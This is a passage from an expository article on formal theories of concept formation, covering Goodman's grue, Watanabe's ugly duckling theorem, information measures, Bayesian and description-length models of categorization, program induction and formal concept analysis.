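# Formal theories of how agents form concepts and categories

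## What a theory of concept formation has to explain

A concept is an agent's internal representation of a kind, a property or a regularity, such as *dog*, *heavy* or *things that break when dropped*. People use concepts to sort what they meet, infer what they have not seen, remember and decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), this much is generally agreed, but almost everything else about concepts is disputed. Formal theories of concept formation are attempts to state mathematically how an agent comes to have the concepts it has, or which ones it ought to have. They come from philosophy, psychology, statistics and computer science, and all start from the problem that any collection of things can be grouped in a great many ways.

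In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman describes three glasses: one of water, one of hydrochloric acid, and one of water with a drop of red vegetable dye. The two clear liquids look most alike, but someone who wants a drink needs to group the two waters. Goodman also describes baggage at an airport check-in, where a bystander notices shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passengers care about who owns a bag and where it is going. All of these sortings are accurate, since the bags really do have those colours, weights and owners. A theory of concept formation therefore has to explain what, other than accuracy, makes one sorting better than another.

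A concept is in the agent, and a *category* is the set of things in the world that the concept picks out. *Triangular* and *trilateral* are different concepts, one about angles and the other about sides, but they pick out the same category. The standard view in cognitive science is now that concepts are mental representations, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, though some philosophers have treated them as abilities or abstract objects.

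Concept formation also differs from concept learning, in which a teacher has a class in mind and the learner has to find its boundary from examples. An agent forming concepts must decide for itself which classes or variables to have. Psychologists long concentrated on learning. Medin (2010), describing laboratory research on adults, notes that the tasks nearly always involved two categories, that almost all the work was on supervised categorization (participants had the right answers to learn from), and that the models treated the features of each item as fixed. In such experiments, the experimenter chooses the categories before the participants begin.

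### Green and grue

An agent's observations don't determine which concepts it should use. Suppose a physicist measures pressure and volume, and the points so far fall on a straight line. A next point on that line would be like the earlier ones. But a point far off the line would also be like them, because some curve passes through it and all the earlier points. Goodman concluded that the future is certain to resemble the past in some way, so we can't predict anything from the principle that it will.

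Goodman's more famous example uses an invented word to raise the same problem; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it step by step. In the example, every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so there are as many positive instances of "all emeralds are grue" as of "all emeralds are green". But for any emerald first examined after t, the first generalization predicts blue and the second predicts green. Since anyone can invent more words of this sort, the same observations fit any number of conflicting predictions.

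Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a colour word's definition does so depends on which words are taken as basic. He defined a partner word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" by mentioning a time: a thing is green if it is examined before t and is grue, or is not examined before t and is bleen. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, and nothing in the grammar or logic of either marks it as the proper one.

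Philosophers call a concept *projectible* if its observed instances support conclusions about unobserved ones. Ordinary concepts also differ in projectibility. One piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence about other copper, but one man in a room who is a third son is no evidence about the birth order of the other men there. Goodman's own account of what makes "green" projectible was *entrenchment*: people have used "green" in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". When two hypotheses fit the record equally well, he favored the one with the better entrenched word. This is a plausible description of how people behave, but it does not explain how an agent forms its first concepts, because an agent that has made no predictions has no entrenched words. Nor does it explain why people came to use "green" rather than "grue".

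Another answer appeals to what would have happened otherwise. Had nobody examined these emeralds before t, they would still have been green, but they would not have been grue, so only their being grue depends on their being examined. A speaker of the grue language can insist instead that the stones would have stayed grue. *Counterfactuals and Grue* defends the answer against this reply, and the defence may well succeed for emeralds. But it relies on knowing what depends on what, which a learner still choosing its variables may not yet know. Swoyer (2003), in *Supplement to Relativism*, draws the more general lesson that every inductive inference, from learning a first language to archaeology, needs some restriction on the hypotheses considered, and that favouring projectible concepts is one way to impose it.

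### The ugly duckling theorem

A theory could restrict concepts to groups of similar things, but it would then have to explain what makes things similar. The restriction seems to allow "green" and exclude "grue", since grue emeralds from before t do not resemble those from after it. Most psychological theories of categorization rely on similarity in some form, including prototype theory, on which a category is organized around a typical example. But Quine (1969) observed that if similar things are those with many properties in common, the problem just moves to what counts as a property, since any two things are joint members of any number of sets.

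Satosi Watanabe published a theorem in 1969 that formalizes this worry. Suppose there are a finite number of objects and every class of them counts as a property. Then any two objects share exactly as many properties as any other two.

One can check this by hand with three objects, say two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D. There are eight possible classes: the empty class, {A}, {B}, {D}, {A, B}, {A, D}, {B, D} and {A, B, D}.

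| Pair | Classes that contain both | Classes that contain exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | {A, B}, {A, B, D} | {A}, {B}, {A, D}, {B, D} |
| A and D | {A, D}, {A, B, D} | {A}, {D}, {A, B}, {B, D} |
| B and D | {B, D}, {A, B, D} | {B}, {D}, {A, B}, {A, D} |

Each pair shares two classes and differs on four. The duckling is as similar to a swan as the swans are to each other, which is where the name comes from.

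The general proof is hardly longer. To build a class, go through the n objects and decide for each whether it is in or out. That is n independent yes-or-no decisions, so there are 2ⁿ classes. To build a class that contains two particular objects, put those two in and decide freely about the remaining n − 2, which gives 2ⁿ⁻² classes. The number does not depend on which two objects one started with. (Goodman, who gives the same argument, leaves out the empty class and so counts seven classes for three objects. The shared classes still come to two, because nothing belongs to the empty class.)

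Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, restates the theorem for descriptions. This version doesn't depend on treating every arbitrary collection as a property, so it avoids the objection that {A, D} isn't a real one. If descriptions can be joined with "and", "or" and "not", the proportion of properties that two different things share is again always one third, at least when the number of descriptions is finite, so a raven resembles a writing desk as much as it resembles a magpie.

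Blumson considers several ways to avoid the problem by admitting fewer properties and finds that they fail, some because they leave too many properties and others because they leave too few. Admitting only properties that something actually has changes nothing, since every shared property is one that something has. Admitting only the most specific descriptions, each of which fixes everything about a thing, leaves different things with nothing in common. The philosopher David Armstrong held an intermediate view, on which *red and square* is a property if something is both red and square, but a disjunction of two different properties is not a property. This fails too, because *red* is equivalent to *red, or both red and square*. That is a disjunction of two properties, so by Armstrong's rule it can be a property only if the two are the same, which makes *red* identical with *red and square*.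 The same reasoning makes *square* identical with *red and square*. Each thing then has only one property, and no two different things resemble each other.

Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties and weight them. If the class of the two swans, {A, B}, has a weight of 3 and every other class has a weight of 1, the swans share properties with a total weight of 4, while either swan shares only 2 with the duckling. Admitting some properties and excluding others is a special case of this, with weights of one and zero. Blumson also argues that a disjunction should never weigh more than either of its parts, and that *red or orange* should outweigh *yellow or purple*, because red and orange things look somewhat alike. The proposal works for finite collections of properties, provided something determines the weights, but it still has difficulties with infinite ones.

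An agent that never thinks about weights still assigns them implicitly through its list of features. Suppose the agent records whether each bird is white and whether it wears a ring on its leg. Swan A is white and ringed, swan B is white and unringed, and the duckling is grey and unringed. The duckling then agrees with B on one feature and with A on none. Now replace *ringed* with *white if and only if ringed*, which is true of A and the duckling and false of B. The new list carries the same information, because anyone who knows a bird's colour and the new feature can work out whether it has a ring. Yet the duckling now agrees with A on one feature and with B on none. *Grue* can be constructed in the same way. If every emerald is either green or blue, a grue emerald is one that is green if and only if someone examines it before t. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a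 general theorem that covers both cases.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, take Goodman's criticism seriously and examine how people actually judge similarity. Judgments change with context. In an experiment by Lawrence Barsalou, people found a snake and a raccoon much more alike when the context was pets than when no context was stated. Judgments also change with training. Physics novices group problems by their surface features, while experts group them by the underlying principles. But these shifts are systematic, and different people agree fairly well in their ratings. Medin and colleagues argue that the process of comparing two things helps to fix the respects in which people compare them. A theory of concept formation therefore has to explain why the weights people use are systematic even though logic leaves them arbitrary.

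Even a fixed measure of likeness is not enough to produce categories. In 1928 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed to recover qualities from likeness alone, by grouping together items that are all like one another. Goodman found two problems with this rule. First, if one disc is half red and half blue, another half blue and half yellow, and a third half yellow and half red, each pair shares a colour, so the rule groups all three, though no colour is common to them all. Second, if green appears only alongside black, every green thing is already in the group of black things, so the rule never finds a class of green things. How much these problems damage Carnap's project is disputed, but they show that a complete table of pairwise similarities can still leave out the categories one wanted.

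### Models that predict alike and differ inside

Besides grouping what they see, agents posit things they do not see, which leaves them even more options. An *observed variable* is a quantity whose values an agent's model predicts; X1 and X2 will stand for two of them. A *latent variable* is one the agent posits to explain the observed ones.

Let X1 and X2 be the readings of two thermometers in a room, each either "warm" or "cold". The readings always agree, and each occurs on half of the days. In one model, a latent room temperature with two values determines both readings. In another, the room has four hidden states, two that make both thermometers show "warm" and two that make both show "cold". A third model has no latent variable, only a wire by which X2 copies X1. All three give a probability of one half to warm-warm and one half to cold-cold, so no number of readings can distinguish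 between them. Heating only the first thermometer and checking whether the second one changes could help test for the wire. No such experiment can distinguish two hidden states from four if the extra states never affect anything observable.

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, considered the thesis that any scientific theory has a rival that fits all possible observations equally well, contradicts it, and is more than the same theory in other words. He left open whether the thesis is true. The last condition matters because swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a textbook also produces a text that seems to contradict the original, but the physics is the same.

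The weaker point, that people can behave alike while differing internally, is much harder to doubt. In an earlier image, Quine compares people who share a language to bushes clipped into the same elephant shape, whose twigs run differently underneath. For example, a man who cannot see the difference between red and green may learn from brightness and context to apply "red" to nearly all the right things. His category then nearly matches everyone else's, even though what goes on inside him when he applies the word is different.

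### Measures of information

Many formal theories of concepts state their conditions in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A four-sided die is enough to introduce the measures these theories use.

The *entropy* of a variable X is the average number of bits needed to state its value. It is given by H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the value x and the sum runs over all values. A fair four-sided die has an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no answers identify the face. *Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the average number of bits still needed once Y is known. If X is the die roll and Y is whether it is odd or even, H(X|Y) is 1 bit, because two equally likely faces remain.

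*Mutual information* is the saving, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). For the die and its parity, it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The measure is symmetric, so knowing the roll saves as many bits in stating the parity as knowing the parity saves in stating the roll. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

*KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the average number of extra bits needed to code data from a distribution P with a code made for a wrong model, the distribution Q. Its formula is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]. Suppose a loaded four-sided die lands only on 1 or 2, equally often. A code made for this die needs one bit per roll, but a code made for a fair die uses two, so the divergence is 1 bit. The order of P and Q matters. A code made for the loaded die has no codeword for 3 or 4, so the divergence is infinite when that code is used for a fair die.

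Those four measures need probabilities, whereas *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), applies to a single object x. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has a complexity of perhaps a couple of hundred bits, enough for an instruction to print "0" a million times. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

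No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every x. The complexity also depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant, because a program in one language will run in another with the addition of a fixed-length translator. The constant hardly matters for long data, but for a record of a few dozen emeralds it may be larger than the complexity itself, and a programming language could have "grue" among its basic commands.

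### Questions for any theory

A theory of concept formation has to explain what selects a concept, since something must determine the weights. Some philosophers appeal to natural kinds, groupings that exist whether or not anyone draws them, and others to the purposes of whoever does the sorting. The theory also has to explain when a suitable concept exists. Nothing may satisfy a strict definition of a good concept, or the definition may miss the intended class, as Carnap's rule missed green. If something does satisfy the definition, it may not be unique, and two learners with the same data and the same definition could end up with different concepts, like the two hidden states and the four.

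A theory also has to account for the purpose a concept serves, since a grouping that makes prediction easy may not be the best one for choosing a drink or talking to a stranger. Agents also need to be able to revise their concepts. People once classified whales as fish, and correcting this took more than learning a new fact about whales. It changed part of their *ontology*, the set of variables and kinds they used to model the world. A theory should explain how agents make such revisions and what happens to the beliefs and goals that used the old terms.

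Finally, a theory has to account for how much computation concept formation takes. An agent that records twenty yes-or-no features can distinguish 1,048,576 kinds of object. The number of possible classes of those kinds has more than 315,000 digits, so the agent cannot select its concepts by searching through all of them.

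## Concepts as the hypotheses a learner finds probable and short to state

An agent that cannot search every possible class can still rank the ones it can consider. On the Bayesian account, a concept is a hypothesis about which things belong together, and the agent ranks its hypotheses by probability. This account treats the weights that the ugly duckling theorem leaves open as degrees of belief, which the agent should update by the rules of probability as it sees examples.

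### The size principle

Suppose a computer program outputs "yes" for some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and "no" for the rest. Told that 16, 8, 2 and 64 all get a "yes", most people conclude that the program accepts powers of two, although "even numbers" and "numbers under 80" also fit the examples. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* explains this preference with a Bayesian model.

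Each hypothesis h in the model is a set of numbers that the program might accept. It has a *prior* probability, p(h), which is the learner's degree of belief in it before seeing any examples. The *likelihood* is the probability of the examples if h is correct. Tenenbaum assumes that someone draws the n examples X at random from the numbers the program accepts, so

p(X|h) = 1/|h|ⁿ if h contains all the examples, and 0 otherwise,

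where |h| is how many numbers h contains. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the *posterior* probability p(h|X). To predict whether the program will accept a new number, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it.

There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, and fifty even numbers up to 100. The example 16 has a probability of 1/6 if the program accepts powers of two and 1/50 if it accepts even numbers, so it favours powers of two by a factor of about 8. Four examples favour them by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, before taking the priors into account. If the program accepted every even number, four random examples would be very unlikely to all be powers of two. Tenenbaum calls this preference for the smaller of two hypotheses that fit the examples the *size principle*.

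The same calculation gives a different sort of answer when the examples are 16, 23, 19 and 20. No simple arithmetical rule covers these, but many ranges do. The range 16–23 contains eight numbers and 15–24 contains ten, so the examples favour the narrower range by a factor of only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4. Dozens of overlapping ranges keep some probability. All of them contain 21, but fewer contain 25 and very few contain 40, so the learner's confidence falls gradually as numbers get further from the examples. In this model, following a rule and judging by similarity are the same process, with the probability concentrated on one hypothesis in the first case and spread over many in the second. Psychologists had often treated them as separate mental processes.

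Tenenbaum tested the model on eight people, who rated how likely each of 30 test numbers was to belong with the examples. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, rating 8 slightly higher than 9. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 0 or 1, depending on whether it was a power of two. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings dropped below one half about two or three numbers outside the range of the examples. The model used 5,083 hypotheses, made up of all ranges of consecutive numbers and 33 mathematical properties such as "prime" or "ends in 3", and it accounted for 91% of the variance in the ratings. It accounted for 74% when it lacked the size principle and considered only whether each hypothesis fit the examples, and 47% when it used only the smallest hypothesis that fit.

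Tenenbaum found the same ordering in a task where people learned invented words from photographs. People tentatively extended the word "blicket" to other animals after seeing one dalmatian labelled with it, but restricted it to dalmatians after seeing three. The full model accounted for 98% of the variance in this task, compared with 83% and 76% for the two reduced versions.

Eight people is a small sample, but *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game* (2016) contains 272,700 choices from a similar task, and these also show generalization both by rules like "even" and by closeness to the examples. The size principle assumes that the examples are random. If the player instead picks a number and asks about it, every hypothesis that contains the number predicts "yes" with certainty, whatever its size, so small hypotheses lose their advantage.

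### Opening a new category

A player of the number game only has to find the right answer, but an agent sorting unlabelled things must also decide how many categories to have. The psychologist John Anderson addressed this problem around 1990 with his rational model of categorization, which *Rational approximations to rational models* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010) describes in detail.

The model takes objects one at a time. Suppose the agent has already sorted n objects, M of which are in some particular category. Before the agent looks at the next object's features, the probabilities are:

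- cM / ((1 − c) + cn) that it belongs to that category;
- (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + cn) that it belongs to a new one.

Here c is the *coupling probability*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how readily the agent groups objects together. Larger categories are more likely to gain new members. The probability of a new category shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, so the agent doesn't need to fix the number of categories in advance.

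Statisticians had independently arrived at the same rule in the *Dirichlet process mixture* model. They usually write the two probabilities as M/(n + α) and α/(n + α), where α = (1 − c)/c.

Suppose an agent has put three swans in one category, all of them white, large and long-necked, and now meets a small, grey, short-necked duckling. With c at one half, α is 1, so the prior probability is 3/4 for the swans' category and 1/4 for a new one. If the agent starts with no opinion about how common each feature is, it adds one to the count of each value, so after three white birds the probability that the next member of the category is grey is 1/5. Size and neck length work the same way, so the duckling's three features together have a probability of 1/125 in the swans' category. A new category has no members yet, so each feature has a probability of 1/2 and the three together have a probability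 of 1/8.

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 3/4 × 1/125 = 0.006 for the swans' category and 1/4 × 1/8 = 0.031 for a new category, so the new category has a posterior probability of 84%. A bird that was grey but otherwise like the swans would have a 75% probability of joining them. The result also depends on the coupling probability, c. If c were 0.9, even the duckling would more likely than not be grouped with the swans.

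Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people represent a category by a single prototype or by all the examples they remember. Sanborn and colleagues explain that these are the extremes of a scale, which runs from one cluster for the whole category to one for each object. Anderson's model can use any number of clusters between these extremes.

The drawback is the amount of computation, because an ideal learner would consider every possible sorting, and just ten objects can be sorted in 115,975 ways. Anderson's procedure puts each object in its most probable category and never moves it again, so the result depends heavily on the order in which the objects arrive, although the prior over complete sortings does not depend on order. Sanborn and colleagues tried methods that statisticians use for the same problem. One, a particle filter, keeps a small sample of possible sortings and updates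 it with each object. It described people's judgments well even with a sample of one. With a sample of one, the learner holds a single sorting at any moment, chosen partly by chance, which seems much more psychologically plausible than weighing every possibility.

*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) keeps much of Anderson's approach but changes the learner's goal. It proposes that people form the categories that have the most mutual information with the features of things, and that they arrange these categories in a tree. On twelve geometric figures from a classic experiment, the rank correlation between the model's predictions and people's confidence ratings was 0.95, compared with 0.91 for Anderson's model. That is a small difference on twelve items, and the comparison can't show whether the new goal or the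 tree structure helped, because the model changes both.

In another experiment, with a more informative result, sixteen people learned two categories of nonsense words, each with an exception that looked more like a member of the other category. People got the exceptions wrong for about the first half of the 560 trials and then began to get them right. Griffiths, Canini and colleagues (2007), in *Unifying Rational Models of Categorization via the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process*, had modelled this with an extension of Anderson's approach. MacLellan and colleagues reproduced it too, but they did so by setting one parameter to 2. This parameter is the strength of the model's initial assumption that all feature values are equally common. When it was below 0.6, the model classified the exceptions correctly from the start.

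### Short codes and probable hypotheses

The same theory can also be stated without mentioning belief. According to the principle of *minimum description length*, which the engineer Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best hypothesis is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data. This description consists of a statement of the hypothesis, followed by the data encoded with its help. A more elaborate hypothesis takes longer to state, so it is better only if it shortens the encoded data by more than it lengthens the statement.

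Choosing the hypothesis with the shortest complete description amounts to choosing the most probable one. The best code gives something with probability p a codeword of about −log₂ p bits, so more probable things get shorter codewords. The complete description therefore takes −log₂ p(h) − log₂ p(X|h) bits, which is smallest when p(h) × p(X|h) is largest. Conversely, a code that takes L bits to state h implies a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so choosing a code is equivalent to choosing a prior.

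Tenenbaum's model divides half of the prior probability equally among the 33 mathematical properties, so each has a probability of 1/66 and takes 6.0 bits to state.

| Description of 16, 8, 2, 64 | Stating the hypothesis | Stating the numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6.0 bits | 4 × 2.6 bits | 16.4 bits |
| Even numbers | 6.0 bits | 4 × 5.6 bits | 28.6 bits |
| Plain list of numbers up to 100 | none | 4 × 6.6 bits | 26.6 bits |

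The first two totals differ by 12.2 bits, which corresponds to the earlier factor of 4,800, since 2 to the power 12.2 is about 4,800. The last row shows that description length also gives a test of when a concept is worth having at all. "Even numbers" is true of all four examples, but using it makes the description longer than a plain list. It saves one bit per number and takes six bits to state, so it shortens the description only from the seventh number on, while "powers of two" does so from the second.

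The two forms of the theory differ in that a Bayesian learner averages over its hypotheses, whereas a learner using minimum description length, at least in this two-part version, picks one. The difference hardly matters for 16, 8, 2 and 64. It matters for 16, 23, 19 and 20, because a learner that settled on the range 16–23 would reject 24 outright, which people don't do.

### Boolean complexity

If people prefer short descriptions, concepts with longer descriptions should be harder to learn. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) reports a test of this for concepts defined by logical rules over yes-or-no features. The *Boolean complexity* of such a concept is the number of times features appear in the shortest equivalent formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not". "Large and dark, or large and not dark" reduces to "large" and has a complexity of 1,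 but "large and dark, or neither large nor dark" can't be reduced and has a complexity of 4.

Feldman's 215 participants saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. For each concept, a screen showed all the members of a made-up species above all the non-members. The display lasted five seconds for each amoeba in the smaller group. Participants then classified every amoeba one at a time. Feldman tested every logically distinct concept with three or four features and two, three or four members, 41 in all. He also tested most of them with the larger group labelled as the species.

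People did worse as complexity rose and better when the smaller group was the species, and the two effects together explained about half of the variance. The second effect explains why people learn "large and dark" more easily than "large or dark", even though the formulas are equally long. Both concepts divide the four combinations of size and shade into one and three, but "large and dark" picks out the one and "large or dark" picks out the three. Earlier researchers knew about the difference in difficulty, and many took it as a sign that logical complexity was not what mattered.

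In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called this an important result within a restricted domain and asked how far it would extend. The result also has a problem within that domain. Feldman's evidence included six much-studied concepts, types I to VI, which Roger Shepard and two colleagues had tested in 1961. Each concept is defined on three features and has four members. People find type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which are about equally hard, and then type VI. Feldman reported that Boolean complexity predicts this order exactly. In the table, 1 means a feature is present and 0 means it is absent.

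| Type | Members | Feldman's complexity | Shorter formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 1 | |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | 4 | |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | 6 | 4 |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | 6 | 5 |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | 6 | |
| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 10 | |

Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, so Feldman used approximate methods, which missed some of the shortest formulas. Type III can be stated as "neither the first nor the third, or the third but not the second", which mentions features only four times, the same number as type II, yet people find type II easier. Such corrections break the exact match between formula length and difficulty for the six most famous concepts, though the broad trend across all 41 may well survive.

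The order of difficulty also changes with the materials. When the features are hard to attend to separately, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, people find type II harder than types III, IV and V. The formulas don't change, so the difference has to come from how people represent the objects.

### Concepts as programs

Counting the symbols in a concept's shortest formula gives a crude measure of its prior probability. In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) built a full Bayesian model out of logical rules. (This is the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman, not the philosopher who invented "grue".) A small grammar generates each rule through a series of choices: whether to add another condition, whether to add another alternative, which feature to mention and what value to give it. Each choice has a probability, so a rule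 that needs more choices has a lower prior. The grammar can therefore assign priors to an unlimited number of rules without anyone setting them by hand.

In one test case, people learn a category from nine training items with four features each. The rule "the first feature is absent" gets seven of the nine right. The rule "the first and third are absent, or the second and fourth are absent" gets all nine right, but its prior is tens of thousands of times lower. The model allows for the chance that any example is a fluke, so each example a rule gets wrong multiplies the rule's likelihood by e⁻ᵇ, where b is an adjustable number. With b at 1, the simple rule is tied for the highest posterior probability, at 23%. With b at 6, the complicated rule has the highest, at 6%, and the simple one has 3%. Showing the training set N times has the same effect as multiplying b by N, so the model moves from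 simple rules to accurate ones as training goes on.

The model accounted for 98% of the variance in how people classified the sixteen possible items, with b as its only adjustable parameter. It also answers a standard objection to the theory that concepts are rules, which is that a rule either applies or doesn't, yet people regard a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. Under the model, a learner who is unsure which exact rule is right will treat some members as more typical, because more of the probable rules include them. In the experiment, the item with all four features absent never appeared in training, but people put it in the first category 82% of the time, more than any other new item. Most of the probable rules put that item in the first category, while their classifications of other items vary.

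For the six Shepard types, the model predicts error rates of 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48%, which matches the human order. It separates types II and III even though their shortest formulas are the same length, partly because its prior slightly favours rules that reuse a feature, and type II needs only two features while type III needs three.

Rules of this sort form a very limited language. Many cognitive scientists think that people have a richer *language of thought*, in which a concept is more like a computer program. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, used this idea to model how children learn to count. Children learn the meaning of "one", then "two", then "three", taking months over each, and then quite suddenly grasp how all the number words work. The model's language has operations on small sets and allows a program to call itself.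 With little data, the most probable programs handle the first few words case by case. As data accumulate, a single program that counts through the list of number words becomes more probable than one that keeps adding special cases, and the model makes the same sudden shift.

All these models keep the basic vocabulary they start with, but program-induction systems with growing libraries can add to theirs. The best known is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021. It writes programs to solve a set of tasks, looks for pieces that recur across the solutions, and adds a piece to its library as a new basic command if this reduces the combined length of the library and the programs. For example, writing out a ten-symbol routine in five programs takes fifty symbols, while defining it once and calling it by a one-symbol name takes fifteen. If the routine occurred only once,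 it would not be worth naming, because the total would rise from ten symbols to eleven. DreamCoder thus applies minimum description length to the vocabulary itself, which gives a clear account of how a learner could acquire a concept that later concepts build on.

More recent work tries to do this without ready-made tasks. Wu (2025), in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, models a learner that receives only a sequence of symbols. The learner joins symbols that repeatedly occur together into chunks. It treats chunks that occur in similar contexts as values of one variable, which can then form part of larger chunks. In her experiments, people also learned such abstract patterns and applied them to new sequences.

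*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. A learner sees pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden program has moved, rotated or filled the shapes in them. It isn't told what the basic operations are or which pairs come from the same program. There are eight levels, each with 250,000 training pairs, and the programs get longer at higher levels. None of the seven learning systems tested got past the second level. They had trouble both finding reusable operations and combining several of them. Even if shortness is the right standard for choosing a vocabulary of operations, a learner still needs a way to find a short vocabulary.

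### How much the prior and the language decide

The size principle follows from an assumption about sampling, but probability theory does not determine the prior. Suppose a learner gave the same prior to every possible set of numbers from 1 to 100. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, it would consider 32 as likely as 87, because for every set that contains 32 but not 87 there is one of the same size that contains 87 but not 32. The same holds for any two numbers it had not seen, so it would learn nothing about them. The size principle also favours some odd hypotheses. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" fits the four examples and contains only four numbers, so its likelihood is (6/4)⁴, or about 5, times that of "powers of two". People ignore it because its prior is so low.

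Tenenbaum based the two kinds of hypothesis in his model, arithmetical properties and ranges, on an analysis of how people judge the similarity of the digits 0 to 9. This is a sensible way to model people, but it means that the model explains how people revise their weights, while the starting weights come largely from people themselves.

A theorist who derives the prior from a language still has to choose the language. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that all their results depend on which features they treat as basic. For example, one can describe a rectangle by its height and width or, just as completely, by the sum and difference of the two. A rule that is short in one description can be long in the other, so the model's predictions depend on which description it uses.

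The usual reply, that evidence will eventually outweigh the choice of language, holds only when the competing hypotheses give the observations different probabilities. Changing languages alters description lengths by at most a constant, the length of a translator. If a translator takes 100 bits, the change could put "powers of two" at a disadvantage of up to 100 bits against "even numbers". Each random example reduces that disadvantage by about 3 bits, so 33 examples would be enough to remove it. But "green" and "grue" give the same probability to everything anyone observes before the critical date, so no number of emeralds observed before then can offset a difference in their description lengths.

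A better reply is that we can test which language people use. Suppose people had a basic operation for "exactly one of these two". Type VI in the table above would then need only three mentions of features, fewer than type III, and should be fairly easy to learn, but it is the hardest of the six. The data on learning therefore count against that language and in favour of one with "and", "or" and "not". Learners can also improve their languages, as the library systems do, so a starting vocabulary that was merely adequate might matter less over time. These replies make a good case that the theory has empirical content as an account of human concepts, but they don't show that a learner with a different language would be making a mistake.

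Another difficulty is that description length measures a whole description, so it may not favour one way of dividing that description into concepts over another. Suppose half of the birds an agent meets are white and, regardless of colour, one in ten wears a ring. Recording colour takes 1 bit per bird, and recording the ring takes 0.47 bits on average. Now suppose the agent replaces *ringed* with the artificial feature *white if and only if ringed*. Half of the birds have this feature, so recording it on its own takes 1 bit. But once the colour is known, the feature is exactly as predictable as the ring was, so a code that records colour first can record the feature in 0.47 bits. The total is 1.47 bits either way, so code length gives no reason to prefer the ordinary feature. Similarly, the shortest program for a large body of data could have no part that stands for anything recognisable.

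One solution is to restrict the code. If the code must record each feature separately, the artificial feature requires an extra half bit per bird, and the agent should prefer *ringed*. Anderson's model and the model by MacLellan and colleagues both restrict the code in this way, because they assume that features are independent within a category. Condensation, a more recent theory, restricts the code by specifying what a reader must be able to look up in it.

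Reuse also favours separate parts, since a library routine that does one job can serve in many programs. But the library will separate two operations only if the learner meets a task that uses one without the other. As long as every shape that rotates also moves up, the shortest library will have a single command for both.

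## Concepts as closed sets of attributes or regions of a similarity space

A learner that ranks hypotheses by probability must already have some hypotheses to rank. Two other theories define which groupings of things are well formed, given a description of those things. Formal concept analysis describes things by yes-or-no attributes, while the theory of conceptual spaces places them on scales such as weight or brightness and measures the distances between them.

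### Formal concept analysis

The German mathematician Rudolf Wille introduced formal concept analysis in the 1980s. According to *Counting Proper Mergings of Chains and Antichains* (2012), he aimed to interpret *lattices*, a kind of abstract ordering, as hierarchies of concepts. The theory starts from a table, called the *formal context*, in which a cross means that an object has an attribute.

| | Flies | Lays eggs | Swims |
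|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | × | × | |
| Penguin | | × | × |
| Bat | × | | |

Two maps connect the rows and the columns. One takes a set of objects, A, to the set A′ of all the attributes they share. The other takes a set of attributes, B, to the set B′ of all the objects that have every attribute in B. A *formal concept* is a pair (A, B) in which A′ = B and B′ = A, so each half determines the other. The set of objects is the concept's *extent* (its category), and the set of attributes is its *intent*.

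The robin and the bat share only flying, and they are the only animals in the table that fly, so together they form a concept. The bat alone does not. Its one attribute is flying, and the robin flies too, so going from objects to attributes and back turns {bat} into {robin, bat}. A set that survives this round trip unchanged is *closed*. Of the eight possible sets of animals, six are closed:

| Extent | Intent |
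|---|---|
| Robin, penguin, bat | None |
| Robin, bat | Flies |
| Robin, penguin | Lays eggs |
| Robin | Flies, lays eggs |
| Penguin | Lays eggs, swims |
| None | Flies, lays eggs, swims |

The other set that fails is {penguin, bat}. These two share no attributes, so the round trip returns all three animals. Swimming is not an intent by itself either, because the only animal in the table that swims also lays eggs.

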